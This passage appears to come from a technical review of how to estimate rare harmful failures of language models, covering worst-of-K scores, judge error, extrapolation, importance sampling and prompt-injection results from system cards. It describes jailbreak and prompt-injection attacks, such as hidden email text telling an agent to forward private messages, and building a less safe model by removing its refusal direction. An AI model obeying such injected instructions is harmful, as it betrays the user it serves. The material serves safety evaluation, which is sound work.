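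The choice of judge can reverse a ranking of models. Chouldechova and colleagues cite an attack that, according to a rule-based judge, succeeded on 24% of requests for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With a judge based on ChatGPT, the rates were 64% and 36%. Defences can also affect a judge's error rate. According to *Position*, Hughes and colleagues found more false alarms on models defended with circuit breakers than on undefended ones. Part of the rise from 2% to 11% that Beyer and colleagues measured for a model with this defence may therefore be judge error.

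A single K can favour either side, so a fair report gives the worst-of-K result for every K from 1 to the largest that the data support. The tester should plot this curve twice, once with the judge's original verdicts and once with the verdicts after human review. If the gap between the two curves widens as K grows, false alarms are accumulating.

Other researchers usually can't make these corrections later from published averages. Chouldechova and colleagues ran new experiments because the existing logs weren't detailed enough for their analysis. Evaluators should therefore publish, for each prompt, both the number of responses the judge flagged and the number that people confirmed as failures.

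## How can failures too rare to sample be estimated?

If a prompt produces a harmful reply once in a million draws on average, a tester needs about three million draws to have a 95% chance of seeing one, and many more to measure how often they occur. An estimate based on c harmful replies has a relative standard error of about 1/√c, so reducing that error to 10% takes about 100 harmful replies, or about 100 million draws for this one prompt.

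Researchers have tried four ways to avoid sampling so many replies. They extrapolate from smaller tests, sample in ways that produce harmful replies more often, predict how bad the worst prompt will be from the bad ones already seen, or search directly for a harmful reply.

### Predicting many attempts from a few

Feng and colleagues make n attempts at each request and predict ASR@N for a much larger N. The shortcut described earlier, which puts each request's observed failure rate into 1 − (1 − p)^N, sets p to 0 for every request that produced no failures in the test. If 80% of requests produce no failures in 100 attempts, the shortcut's estimate of ASR@N can't exceed 20% for any N.

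Their method, SABER, uses the results for all requests together. It assumes that p varies across requests according to a Beta distribution, a family of curves between 0 and 1 with density proportional to

$$p^{\alpha-1}(1-p)^{\beta-1}$$

A small α means many requests have a p close to zero, and a large β means few have a high p. The test records how many requests failed zero times, once, twice and so on, and the software finds the α and β that make those counts most probable.

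Under this assumption, the share of requests that survive N attempts shrinks roughly in proportion to N^(−α). Comparing the shares at n and N gives

$$\mathrm{ASR@}N \approx 1-(1-\mathrm{ASR@}n)\left(\frac{n}{N}\right)^{\alpha}$$

Suppose 20% of requests produce a failure within 100 attempts and α is 0.3. Since (100/1,000)^0.3 is about 0.5, about half of the 80% that produced no failure in 100 attempts should also produce none in 1,000. That leaves 40% without a failure, so the predicted ASR@1,000 is 60%. Hughes and colleagues reported in 2024 that success rates under repeated attempts follow an approximate power law, and the Beta model offers an explanation.

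Feng and colleagues tested the method on 159 HarmBench requests with three attacks, two models and two judges, which gives 12 combinations. Using 100 attempts per request to predict the result of 1,000, SABER was off by 1.66 percentage points on average and the shortcut by 12.04. The paper's introduction gives 1.25 for SABER, but the abstract gives 1.66, which matches the average of the 12 errors in the results table. SABER's largest error was a prediction of 82.5% when the true figure was 88.6%. Nine of its 12 predictions were too low and two were too high, so its errors tend to understate the risk.

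Much smaller tests sometimes worked too. In one combination, the prediction for 50 attempts from only ten attempts per request was 93.1%, and the true figure was 93.3%. The shortcut gave 70.6%. Using only 40 of the 159 requests raised the average error to 2.9 percentage points.

The formula can also be solved for the number of attempts needed to reach a given success rate. In the worked example, reaching 95% would take about a million attempts with α = 0.3 but only about 10,000 with α = 0.6. Risk therefore grows faster with repetition when α is larger. The paper's comment on this formula reverses this relationship by mistake.

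Differences in this growth explain the ranking reversal on GPT-4.1-mini described earlier. The attack that had taken the lead by the 15th attempt randomly changes letters in the request, while the other adds machine-written text. By 1,000 attempts, the letter-changing attack led 93% to 75%.

The simple formula is less accurate when success rates are low, because it assumes that n and N are both much larger than β. Feng and colleagues found that β was usually below 2, but it is about 91 in the worked example, which uses a Beta distribution with α = 0.3 and a 20% success rate at 100 attempts. The exact calculation then gives 53% at 1,000 attempts, while the simple formula gives 60%. Feng and colleagues' correction closes this gap by adding β + (α − 1)/2 to each number of attempts. Testers who send plain requests without an attack will probably need it.

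A more serious weakness is that a Beta distribution implies that every request fails eventually. If half the requests in the example had a p of exactly 0, the success rate could never pass 50%, so it couldn't reach the predicted 60%. Feng and colleagues describe a version of the model that includes a share of unbreakable requests. But 100 attempts are too few to distinguish a p of 0 from a p of one in a million, so the data provide very little information about how large that share is.

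The evidence also comes only from strong attacks and modest extrapolations. Predicting 1,000 attempts from 50, a twentyfold increase, gave an average error of 2.3 percentage points, but the true ASR@1,000 was between 72% and 100% in every combination. By comparison, Olmo-3-7B failed on only 17.9% of plain requests after 10,000 draws. SABER seems reliable for predicting 1,000 attempts from 50 or 100 when an attack often works. A prediction for a million attempts on a model that rarely fails would depend almost entirely on the assumed shape of the curve near zero.

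### Sampling from a less safe model

Importance sampling estimates a model's failure probability from the replies of another model that fails more often. Each harmful reply gets a weight, equal to its probability under the tested model divided by its probability under the unsafe one. The average weight, counting harmless replies as 0, estimates p:

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\frac{P(r_j \mid x)}{Q(r_j \mid x)}\,J(x, r_j)$$

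Here $r_1$ to $r_k$ are replies from the unsafe model, P and Q are their probabilities under the tested and unsafe models, and J is the judge's mark.

Suppose there are only two possible harmful replies, A and B, and the tester draws 100 replies from the unsafe model.

| Reply | Probability in the tested model | Probability in the unsafe model | Weight | Expected number in 100 draws | Total weight |
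|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 0.9999 | 0.55 | counts as 0 | 55 | 0 |
| Harmful reply A | 0.00008 | 0.40 | 0.0002 | 40 | 0.008 |
| Harmful reply B | 0.00002 | 0.05 | 0.0004 | 5 | 0.002 |

The weights add up to 0.010, and dividing by 100 gives 0.0001, the correct p. A hundred draws from the tested model itself would include no harmful reply 99% of the time.

Angell and colleagues build the unsafe model from the tested one. They compare the model's internal activations on harmful and harmless requests, treat the average difference as a "refusal direction", and partly remove it while the model generates text. Two adjustments keep the unsafe model closer to the original. One mixes in some of the original's token probabilities at every step. The other switches back to the original after the first few tokens. From then on the two models' token probabilities are identical, so later tokens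 don't affect the weight. Switching back early suits models with shallow safety training, because the unsafe model is mainly needed for the opening of the reply.

The researchers used a tenth of the StrongREJECT requests to choose the method's settings, then drew 1,000 replies per request from the unsafe model. The estimates mostly agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary draws. Overall, the method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples for the same accuracy, and about 500 samples were enough to estimate a failure probability of around one in 10,000.

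The method also worked for failures other than harmful compliance. Angell and colleagues asked two models leading but harmless questions, 20 to test for flattery and 20 for invented facts. Importance sampling was at least as accurate as ordinary sampling at every sample size, and it helped more with flattery, which was much rarer.

The tester needs access to the model's weights to change its activations and to calculate the probability of each reply. This means that only the developer can use the method on a closed model.

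Importance sampling can also fail without visible signs. Suppose the tested model has a third harmful reply, C, with probability 0.0001, which the unsafe model produces only once in a million draws. The true p is now 0.0002. A run of 100 draws will almost never include C, so the estimate usually stays near 0.0001, half the true value. In the rare run that does include C, its weight of 100 pushes the estimate to about 1. These rare overestimates keep the method correct on average.

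Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* that longer replies make the weights less stable. A reply's weight is the product of the probability ratios of all its tokens. If the two models' probabilities differ by 5% in the same direction on each of 200 tokens, the weight changes by a factor of about 17,000.

Yang and colleagues also object that earlier methods need examples of the rare behaviour to build the unsafe model, and those examples may themselves be too rare to find by sampling. The objection applies to the flattery experiment, where Angell and colleagues started from replies that showed the trait. It applies less to the refusal experiment, because the refusal direction comes from harmful requests rather than harmful replies.

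Their own method trains a copy of the model to produce the rare event more often, without needing examples of it. A penalty keeps the copy close to the original and becomes stronger when a few replies start to dominate the weights. They tested it on more than 300 rare events with GPT-2 Small, which has about 120 million parameters, and a Gemma-2 model with about 2.6 billion. For one group of events, with probabilities between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁹, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, even after counting the computation for training.

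The estimates are still rough. With 128 draws per estimate on GPT-2, the 95th-percentile error averaged 1.2 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 16, for events rarer than 10⁻⁷. With that error, the estimate for a true probability of 10⁻⁸ could fall anywhere from 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ to 1.6 × 10⁻⁷, which is close enough to distinguish it from one in 100,000. But the group with the 800-fold gain tested whether particular tokens appeared in the text, which is much easier to define than harm, and both models are small.

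### Copying the most promising partial replies

*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) adapts a method from physical simulations. The method, which does not require an unsafe model, generates many replies at once, pauses at regular intervals, and gives more of the remaining computation to those that seem likely to become harmful.

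Suppose the software starts 100 replies, each with a weight of 0.01. After ten tokens, 98 have begun to refuse and two have begun to comply. The software then continues 50 copies from each group. Each group keeps its total weight, 0.98 for refusing and 0.02 for complying, so each complying copy has a weight of 0.0004. If five of the 50 complying copies end up harmful, the estimate of p is 5 × 0.0004, or 0.2%. Ordinary sampling would have continued only two complying replies. If each had a 10% chance of becoming harmful, ordinary sampling would have found no harmful replies 81% of the time.

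The estimate is correct on average however the tester groups the replies, because the tested model generates every token and each group keeps its total weight. Good grouping only reduces the random error. A judge's score is not very informative after only a few tokens, so Liu and colleagues group the replies first by the model's internal state and later by the judge's score.

In one test, a story-writing model with 33 million parameters produced about 1.24 toxic stories per 100,000. Liu and colleagues ran each method 40 times, with 14,336 samples per run. One version of their method gave an average within 1% of the reference value, while Angell and colleagues' method gave an average that was 35% too high.

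The gap between 1% and 35% could be chance. Single runs of both methods varied by more than the value they were estimating, and the standard errors of the 40-run averages were still about 26% and 47% of the reference value.

The variation between runs is more informative. The best version of the weighted ensemble was as precise as ordinary sampling with 2.2 times as many samples. A version that grouped replies only by the judge's score was less precise than ordinary sampling. By the same calculation, Angell and colleagues' method was only as precise as ordinary sampling with 0.6 times as many samples, whereas its own paper reported a 10- to 20-fold saving. The difference may come from the model, the task or how well each team tuned the method, but it suggests that testers shouldn't assume the larger saving in a new setting.

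Liu and colleagues also tried StrongREJECT requests on Llama-3.1-8B, in five runs of 1,024 samples each. For a request about illegal goods with a p of 0.25%, the weighted ensemble gave an estimate of 0.31% and Angell and colleagues' method gave 0.57%. For two other requests, with p of 2.6% and 3.8%, the weighted ensemble was about as precise as 1,024 ordinary draws, or slightly less so.

The weighted ensemble has a clearer advantage when the definition of harm changes after the test. In another story experiment, Liu and colleagues lowered the toxicity threshold, which raised the true rate from 4.4 to 28.9 in 100,000. When they rescored the existing samples, the estimates from the versions that used internal states were within about 2% of the new rate. The estimate from Angell and colleagues' method was 58% too low, because its unsafe model suited the narrower definition and rarely wrote the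 milder stories that now counted. A developer who expects to revise a harm policy might therefore prefer the weighted ensemble.

The method can copy only partial replies that the model has already produced. If compliance has to begin with a token of probability one in a million, 1,024 starting replies will almost never include it. Copying helps most when harm results from several moderately unlikely steps. In models with shallow safety training, harmful replies are unlikely mostly because of their first few tokens, so these models' failures may be among the hardest for the method to estimate.

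### Extrapolating from a mixture of two models

In *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts* (2026), Pernice and Aranguri also use a less safe version of the model. They mix its logits with the original model's in different proportions rather than weighting its replies, then measure how often each mixture complies with a request and extrapolate the trend to the original model.

They found that once the compliance rate is below about 50%, its logarithm falls roughly in a straight line as the original model's share increases. Suppose a mixture complies 32% of the time when the original's share is 0.5, 10% at 0.6 and 3.2% at 0.7. The rate falls by a factor of about 3.2 at each step, so after three more steps, to a share of 1, the predicted rate for the original model is 0.1%. A tester can measure the first three rates with a few hundred draws, but the same number of draws from the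 original model would probably produce no harmful responses.

Pernice and Aranguri tested their method on HarmBench requests that Qwen 3 4B refused 100 times in a row. The model complied with some of these at least once in 100,000 draws. The method distinguished those requests from the rest as well as ordinary sampling did with up to 30 times as many draws.

The measure they used, AUROC, is the chance that a method gives a higher score to a randomly chosen request from the first group than to one from the second. It depends only on the order of the estimates, so it would be the same if every estimate were 100 times too high. The result therefore supports using the method to choose which requests to test further, but it doesn't show that the estimated rates are accurate.

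Their method also beat importance sampling. However, they used the version without the refusal direction as the unsafe model, and they don't describe mixing in the original model's probabilities or switching back to the original. Their importance weights were probably much less stable than those from Angell and colleagues' tuned version, so we can't tell from the two papers which method is better.

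Pernice and Aranguri acknowledge that the straight line is an observed pattern that may not hold in other settings. They tested only one model, with 4 billion parameters. The method needs only pass-or-fail results from each mixture, so a tester could apply it to a long conversation or a whole automated attack, where weights would be very unstable.

### Checking estimates of failures nobody has seen

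To check an estimate, a researcher needs a reliable value to compare it with, and for rare failures that value is expensive to get.

| Method | Rarest probability compared with a reference | Source of the reference |
|---|---|---|
| Angell and colleagues, importance sampling | about 10⁻⁴ | 10,000 ordinary draws per request |
| Liu and colleagues, weighted ensemble (example above) | about 10⁻⁵ | about a million ordinary draws |
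| Pernice and Aranguri, mixtures of two models | about 10⁻⁵, ordering only | 100,000 ordinary draws per request |
| Yang and colleagues, trained copy of the model | about 10⁻⁹ | separate estimates for events chosen because they allow them |

The reference rates are also uncertain. One harmful reply in 10,000 draws gives a 95% interval from about 0.0003% to 0.056%, a range of more than 200-fold. Liu and colleagues' value of 1.24 in 100,000 comes from about 13 toxic stories, so the true rate could easily be half as high or two-thirds higher.

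Angell and colleagues left out requests that produced no harm in 10,000 draws, since there was nothing to compare. Their smallest estimates are therefore unverified, including a probability of five in a trillion for Phi-4 on one request. They have indirect evidence that the estimates rank prompts in roughly the right order. In a set of 100 requests, the share that drew at least one harmful reply from Llama-3.1-8B within 100 ordinary draws rose from 11% with the original wordings to 61% with the rewordings that had the highest estimates.

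Researchers also have to decide which errors matter most. Suppose the true p is one in 100,000, and one method estimates one in ten million while another estimates one in 1,000. Both are wrong by a factor of 100. Over a million requests, about ten harmful replies would occur, but the first estimate implies 0.1 and the second implies 1,000. By average absolute error, the first method looks far better, and one that always estimated zero would look nearly as good.

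*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) argues for a measure that reflects the consequences of each kind of error. An underestimate can hide a real failure, while an overestimate causes false alarms or wasted auditing. For a developer deciding whether to release a model, an underestimate is usually worse. The paper proposes a family of scoring rules for comparing estimation methods across many orders of magnitude.

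### Forecasting the worst prompt among many

The sampling methods above estimate p for prompts the tester already has, but users will send many that nobody has tested. If one prompt in 100,000 has a p of 50%, those prompts alone cause an average of five harmful replies per million requests. A test set of 300 prompts would have only a 0.3% chance of including one.

If F(τ) is the share of prompts whose failure probability is at most τ, the chance that at least one of n new prompts exceeds τ is

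$$1 - F(\tau)^n$$

For example, if one prompt in 1,000 has a p above 10%, a set of 1,000 new prompts has a 63% chance of including at least one such prompt, and a set of 10,000 has a chance of over 99.9%.

A small test set gives very little information about the worst prompts in a much larger population. Extreme value theory, a branch of statistics, shows that under fairly general conditions the largest of many independent values, suitably rescaled, follows one of three types of distribution. A forecaster can therefore fit a curve to the worst prompts in a test and extend it to larger numbers of prompts. If the highest p is typically 0.001% among 100 prompts, 0.01% among 1,000 and 0.1% among 10,000, the same trend predicts about 1% among 100,000.

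Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) applied this idea in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. They used the probability of one harmful text they had written in advance because, according to Angell and colleagues, estimating p for every test prompt by repeated sampling would have taken too much computation. A tester with access to the token probabilities can calculate this probability exactly. But it leaves out every other harmful reply, so it could rank two prompts wrongly if one of them usually leads to harm in different words. Angell and colleagues suggest using their own importance-sampling estimates instead.

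They also tested a simpler forecast on the 7,725 rewordings described earlier. They used the distribution of p in 30% of the rewordings to predict the worst cases among the other 70%, with good results. This was a fairly easy test. If they split the individual rewordings at random, as their description suggests, most prompts in the second group had near-copies in the first. The second group was also little more than twice the size of the first, whereas a product might receive millions of times as many prompts as its developer tested.

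Any such forecast assumes that future prompts resemble the tested ones. Jones and colleagues hope that past usage or a small trial release can supply representative prompts for many kinds of risk. That may be reasonable for ordinary users, but an attacker who keeps rewording a request until it works will find prompts that ordinary users almost never send. Searching directly for bad prompts is a better test for such attacks, though it doesn't show how often people will send those prompts.

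Jones and colleagues leave several improvements for later work, including tests of how well the fitted curve matches the data, a check on whether the test set represents the extreme prompts, and a measure of uncertainty. The measure of uncertainty matters a great deal for a release decision, because a forecast of 1% is of little use if the data are also consistent with 0.01% and 50%. Jones and colleagues also suggest updating the forecast as real prompts arrive, so that it depends less on the original test set.

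### Searching for one harmful reply

Feng and colleagues, like the others, estimate how often harm occurs. Lin and colleagues instead ask whether any single harmful reply is likely enough to matter. Their program, Boa, searches for such a reply to a fixed prompt under fixed decoding settings.

"Likely enough" can't mean the same probability for every reply, because longer replies are always less probable. Lin and colleagues set the threshold for a reply of n tokens at

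$$\tau(n) = \varepsilon \cdot L_n$$

where $L_n$ is the average probability of the first n tokens of a reply at least that long, and the tester chooses ε. With ε = 0.01, a harmful reply counts if it is at least 1% as probable as this average.

Boa starts by sampling replies while avoiding words that typically appear in refusals. If that finds no harmful reply, it explores less probable continuations, guided by a score for each partial reply. When it succeeds, it returns the harmful reply, which a person can read and check. This is stronger evidence than a statistical estimate, and developers can use the example in training.

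When Boa finds no harmful reply, the result proves little, because even a long search covers only a tiny share of the possible replies. Lin and colleagues accept that such a result is provisional and applies only to the time allowed for the search. The same limit applies to their test of a model with latent adversarial training, in which Boa found no harmful replies in up to ten minutes per prompt.

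A program can find every reply above a probability threshold if the threshold is high enough. The probabilities of all openings of a given length add up to at most 1, so at most 10,000 of them can have a probability of 0.0001 or higher. The program could extend each of these token by token and drop any that fall below the threshold. But ordinary 200-token replies often have probabilities below one in a billion, and a threshold low enough to include them could require tracking more than a billion openings at every step.

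Even a complete search for replies above a probability threshold wouldn't put a useful upper limit on p. Suppose a model gives harmful replies 10% of the time, split equally among ten million wordings, so that each wording has a probability of one in 100 million. If the threshold is one in a million, the search would find no harmful replies, although one user in ten would receive a harmful reply. Random sampling would reveal the problem within a few dozen draws, and a run of harmless draws, unlike a search that finds nothing, gives an upper limit on p.

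## How are repeated-attempt results reported, and what do they say about real use?

Anthropic publishes a system card, a report on its tests, with each major model. Recent cards give repeated-attempt results mainly for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides an instruction in material that an AI agent reads while working for a user. For example, an email the agent has to summarize might contain hidden text telling it to forward the user's private messages. The attack succeeds if the agent obeys.

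Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, gives the chance that an attacker succeeds within 1, 10 and 15 attempts. The test has 28 scenarios and comes from a partnership between the security company Gray Swan, the UK and US government AI testing bodies and several developers. Competition participants wrote attacks, and the testers kept 1,130 that worked on many models. All models used extended thinking, meaning they reasoned before acting.

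| Model | Success within 1 attempt | Within 15 attempts | Within 15 if every scenario carried the same risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% | 3.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% | 7.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% | 37.6% |

The last column applies the worst-of-K formula to the single-attempt rate. The measured rates are lower, and for GPT-5.6 Sol the difference is far too large to come from rounding. So some scenarios must be much easier to attack than others, and in the hard ones 14 more attempts add little to the chance of success.

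Anthropic points out that one attempt on Sol succeeds more often than 15 on Opus 5. Comparing different values of K is usually unfair, but here it favours Sol, since extra attempts can only help an attacker. Anthropic tested its own models without their extra safeguards and the others through their public services, which may include some, so this also tends to favour the other models. Still, this is a developer's own comparison, and the selected attacks may work better against some models than others. Anthropic says the results for Gemini 3.1 Pro aren't directly comparable, because competitors had attacked that model directly.

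### Counting attempts and counting scenarios

For agents that write code, operate a computer or browse the web, the card reports the share of all attempts that succeeded and the number of scenarios with at least one success. Here are the results for Opus 5 with extended thinking and no extra safeguards. The last column is calculated from the others.

| Setting | Attempts per scenario | Attempts that succeeded | Scenarios with a success | Success rate within those scenarios |
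|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 200 | 0.56% | 13 of 40 | about 1.7% |
| Computer use | 200 | 0.54% | 1 of 14 | about 7.5% |
| Browser use | 10 | 3.70% | 11 of 129 | about 43% |

Coding and computer use have almost the same success rate per attempt, but the risk is distributed very differently across scenarios. In computer use, the average was 0.54% across 14 scenarios, but all 15 or so successes came from one scenario, where about one attempt in 13 worked. The other 13 had no successes in 200 attempts each.

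The right K also differs between settings. At a success rate of 1.7%, ten attempts would break a coding scenario only 16% of the time, so a test with K = 10 would have missed most of the 13. In the browser test, attacks on the vulnerable scenarios succeeded on about 40% of attempts, so K = 10 was enough to find most scenarios of that kind, but it could easily have missed scenarios with a success rate of 1% or 2%.

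The two measures can move in opposite directions. When Anthropic added a safeguard that inspects incoming material, successful coding attempts against Claude Mythos 5 fell from 0.45% to 0.41%, or from about 36 to about 33 in 8,000 attempts, but the number of scenarios with at least one success happened to rise from 8 to 11. These results are no evidence that the safeguard did harm and very little evidence that it helped.

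With Anthropic's strongest safeguards, no browser attack on Opus 5 succeeded in any of the 129 scenarios, with ten attempts at each. By the rule of three, attacks of the same quality could still succeed within ten attempts in up to 2.3% of similar scenarios.

Earlier cards used other values of K. A Gray Swan test of Claude Opus 4.5 found attack success rates of 4.7% on one attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63% within 100, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. If every target had carried the same 4.7% risk on each attempt, the rate within 100 attempts would have been over 99%. For Claude Opus 4.6 operating a computer with extended thinking, VentureBeat reports 17.8% on one attempt and 78.6% within 200. With safeguards, the rate within 200 was 57.1%. The two 200-attempt rates match 11 and 8 scenarios out of 14, so a single scenario moves the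 score by about seven points.

Readers can't infer a trend from these figures, even where K is the same. VentureBeat reports that attacks on Opus 4.6 in a coding environment failed on all 200 attempts. For the later Opus 4.8, Anthropic reports that 7.03% of coding attempts succeeded with extended thinking, again with 200 attempts per scenario. The newer model may be less resistant to attack, but a stronger attacker or different scenarios could also explain the change.

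Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5 (September 2026) reports that the model did about as well as Opus 5, or better, on every prompt-injection test in the card.

### What do the reports leave out?

The Opus 5 card reports results for deliberate misuse differently from those for prompt injection. In one test, the model worked as a coding agent and received 61 malicious requests, such as for malware, ten times each. Anthropic reports only the average refusal rate, 89.00%, which means about 67 of the 610 runs did not end in a refusal. Those 67 runs could come from as few as seven requests or be spread across all 61. The worst-of-10 score, the share of requests that failed at least once in ten attempts, could therefore be anywhere from 11% to 100%. Anthropic evidently has the data to calculate it.

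A second misuse test, in which the model operated a computer, had 112 tasks and a refusal rate of 93.75%. The card doesn't report how many times the model attempted each task. Its prompt-injection section gives K throughout but no temperature. Anthropic may have used the default temperature, since several recent Claude models accept no other value.

The number of runs would still matter even at a stated temperature of 0. Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026), of the chip company Qualcomm, sent 20 harmless prompts to two Claude models ten times each at temperature 0. The replies were identical 98.5% of the time for Haiku 4.5 but only 58.5% for Sonnet 4.6.

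These omissions matter less than leaving K out of the prompt-injection results would, and Anthropic seems to publish more than most developers. VentureBeat describes the Opus 4.8 card as unusual among such reports because it gives separate prompt-injection results for each setting.

### Worst-at-k in medicine

OpenAI's HealthBench, published in 2025, applies repeated sampling to medical advice. It grades each reply against criteria written by doctors. Its worst-at-k score is the lowest grade among k replies to the same conversation, averaged over conversations. This corresponds to the expected maximum severity described earlier, but it uses the minimum because a lower grade means a worse reply.

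Suppose a model's answer to a question about chest pain scores 80% nine times out of ten, and 20% the other time because it omits emergency care. The average score is 74%. The chance that all 16 replies score 80% is 18.5%, so the expected worst-at-16 score is about 31%.

The worst-at-16 score is better understood as the quality of advice that the unluckiest of 16 patients with the same question would get, since few patients ask the same question 16 times. The average measures how good the advice is overall, but it would be the same for a model that always scores 74%, and a hospital would probably prefer that more consistent model.

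The Opus 5 card covers both HealthBench and a related benchmark, HealthBench Professional, so developers other than OpenAI now use this family of tests.

### Why do capability tests look at the best attempt?

Dangerous-capability tests measure whether a model is able to help with something like a cyberattack or a biological weapon. Testers often use a "helpful-only" version, which has had less training to refuse. They also often look at the best of several attempts, because an attacker who needs one working exploit can discard the failures. An average score would make a model that succeeds one time in ten look incapable.

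In a current example, Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos 5.2, people with access to the model worked on research plans, including a scenario about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria). In an account quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Anthropic highlights the highest-rated report, which came from a team of phage experts, and notes that no report so far has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The maximum is the right figure here because a single feasible plan would be cause for concern even if all the others were poor.

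A maximum also depends on the number of attempts. The bacteriophage scenario had 16 participants. Even if each had submitted a separate report, a plan that appears in only one report in 50 would have been missing from all 16 reports 72% of the time.

Some capability tests report the median attempt rather than the best one. To test whether Opus 5 could run a covert influence campaign on social media, Anthropic had a helpful-only version run each of two simulated campaigns eight times at the highest difficulty. The median scores were 23.5 and 26.0 out of 32. A median can miss a rare success. If each run had a 30% chance of reaching a worrying score, there would be a 94% chance that at least one of eight runs reached it, but only a 6% chance that more than half did.

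The median may still suit this threat. Someone running a campaign over several weeks can't easily run it eight times and keep the best version, because the platforms will have banned the accounts from the failed runs. An attacker testing exploits on a private copy of a program can retry without being banned.

### One user, many users and agents

The consequences of a given failure probability depend on who is sampling. Suppose a harmful request has a failure probability of p = 0.5% per response. A worst-of-20 test scores it at 9.5%, the chance of at least one failure in 20 independent samples.

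| Situation | What to calculate | Result | What the worst-of-20 score would suggest |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person tries 20 times | 1 − (1 − p)^20 | 9.5% chance of a harmful reply | 9.5%, which is correct |
| 10,000 people ask once each | 10,000 × p | 50 harmful replies on average | 954 harmful replies, 19 times too many |
| An agent makes 300 draws in one task, each with the same p | 1 − (1 − p)^300 | 78% chance of at least one harmful action | 9.5%, eight times too low |

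Raising K to match the population doesn't solve the problem. If the single-sample rate of harmful replies is 0.5%, the chance that at least one of 10,000 people gets a harmful reply is practically 100%. If the developer cuts that rate tenfold, to 0.05%, the chance is still 99.3%, although the expected number of harmful replies falls from 50 to five. For a large population, the useful figure is the single-sample rate multiplied by the number of requests. The developer has to weight that rate by how often people send each request, and a public benchmark doesn't provide those weights.

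The agent calculation is the least reliable of the three, because an agent's draws aren't independent. One bad decision can make the next more likely, or the agent can undo a mistake. Many of its steps, such as opening a file, also carry almost no risk. Running whole tasks and counting how many contain a harmful action is therefore more reliable than measuring one step and extrapolating. The measured rate per task is then used as p. If 2% of tasks contain a harmful action, a company that runs 1,000 tasks a day should expect about 20 such tasks daily.

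Prompt injection can belong to more than one of these cases. Anthropic calls its tests deliberately permissive because a real attacker usually doesn't know the details of the target and risks detection with repeated attempts. That is a good reason not to treat a score from 200 attempts as the risk to one company. But Anthropic also notes that one hidden instruction on a public web page can reach every agent that reads the page. Each reading is another attempt, even though the attacker posts the instruction only once.

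Anthropic measured a 0.2% attack success rate for one attempt on Opus 5. At that rate, a malicious page read by 10,000 agents would compromise about 20 of them. This is only an illustration, because the 0.2% is an average over many attacks and scenarios and was measured without Anthropic's extra safeguards. A particular instruction might work on no agents, or on nearly every agent doing a certain kind of task.

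### Doesn't every model fail eventually?

If the chance of failure on each attempt, p, is above zero, a large enough K will produce a failure. Llama-3.2-1B's score of 99.5% after 10,000 samples therefore hardly distinguishes it from a worse model. One could object that a worst-of-K result at this scale depends more on how many samples the tester draws than on how safe the model is.

A harmful reply that appears once in thousands of draws may also be of little practical use to someone who can't recognize it. Suppose an attacker draws 10,000 replies to a request for technical instructions, and 9,980 of them are refusals. A simple program can discard the refusals, but only one of the remaining 20 answers would work. An expert, who needs the help least, might pick the right one, but a novice choosing at random has a 5% chance.

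Somebody willing to draw 10,000 samples could instead use an open model and remove most of its refusals with a little training. A rare failure in a commercial model adds to the danger only if that model can provide information that the open one can't.

These points are reasons not to treat a worst-of-10,000 score as the probability of harm. They don't show that rare failures are unimportant, because the argument about recognition assumes one malicious person sorting through many replies, and much harm happens in other ways.

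Angell and colleagues note that people query language models billions of times a day. At that volume, even a very rare failure reaches some people on their first try, without anyone searching for it. Some failures also do more harm when the user doesn't recognize them. A person in distress who receives encouragement to hurt themselves, or a patient who receives a dangerous dose, is at risk because they trust the reply.

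Automatic checking helps a deliberate attacker, because a program can run 10,000 pieces of attack code and report which ones work. Generating and checking them would cost $20 at the $0.002 per reply assumed in the phishing test plan. Prompt injection takes even less effort to check, since the attacker knows it worked when the stolen data arrives. In Anthropic's browser test, a program likewise verified successes by checking what had happened in the simulated environment.

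A small p matters more when the harm is more severe. One phishing email per 10,000 requests adds almost nothing to the supply of phishing emails, but a workable plan for a weapon that could kill thousands would matter at a far lower rate, provided the recipient could carry it out.

K should depend on what limits the attacker. If a person has to judge each answer, a few dozen attempts may be realistic. If a program checks the answers and nobody monitors the attempts, as with an open model on a private computer, 10,000 is a modest number.

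Models still differ a great deal at the values of K that are practical to test, which also weakens the objection that nearly any model fails given enough attempts. The objection is true for a sufficiently large K, but even within 10,000 samples, Olmo-3-7B gave no harmful reply to most requests.

### Counting only attacks that work every time

In May 2026, Monteuuis and colleagues proposed a metric that takes the opposite approach to worst-of-K. Consistency for Attack Success (CAS) counts a jailbreak prompt as successful only if all k verdicts on it are "harmful". They were responding to published attacks that did much worse than reported when they tested them. One prompt worked on only five of ten attempts, although the attack it came from had a reported success rate of 80%.

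This is pass^k with harm counted as success. If the attempts are independent, a prompt that produces a harmful reply with probability p does so on all k attempts with probability p^k. As k grows, the average over prompts falls towards the share of prompts that always produce harmful replies, while worst-of-K rises towards the share that can ever produce one. In the earlier 100-prompt example, 2.9% of prompts would produce at least one harmful reply in ten draws, but only about 0.01% would produce harmful replies in all ten.

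Monteuuis and colleagues tested four attacks on five open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, using two versions of Llama Guard, a safety classifier, to judge the responses. Requiring ten harmful verdicts instead of one lowered the success rate by 12 to 24 percentage points. For PAIR, an attack in which one language model keeps rewriting the request to another, the rate fell from 96% to 80%. They conclude that success rates based on a single verdict are inflated.

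That conclusion doesn't follow, because the drop disappeared when they set the judge's temperature to 0. If each verdict had concerned a newly sampled reply, some prompts would have produced both harmful and harmless replies, and even a perfectly consistent judge would have given mixed verdicts. The ten verdicts therefore seem to be repeated gradings of the same reply, which measure how often the judge's verdict changes rather than how reliably the attack works.

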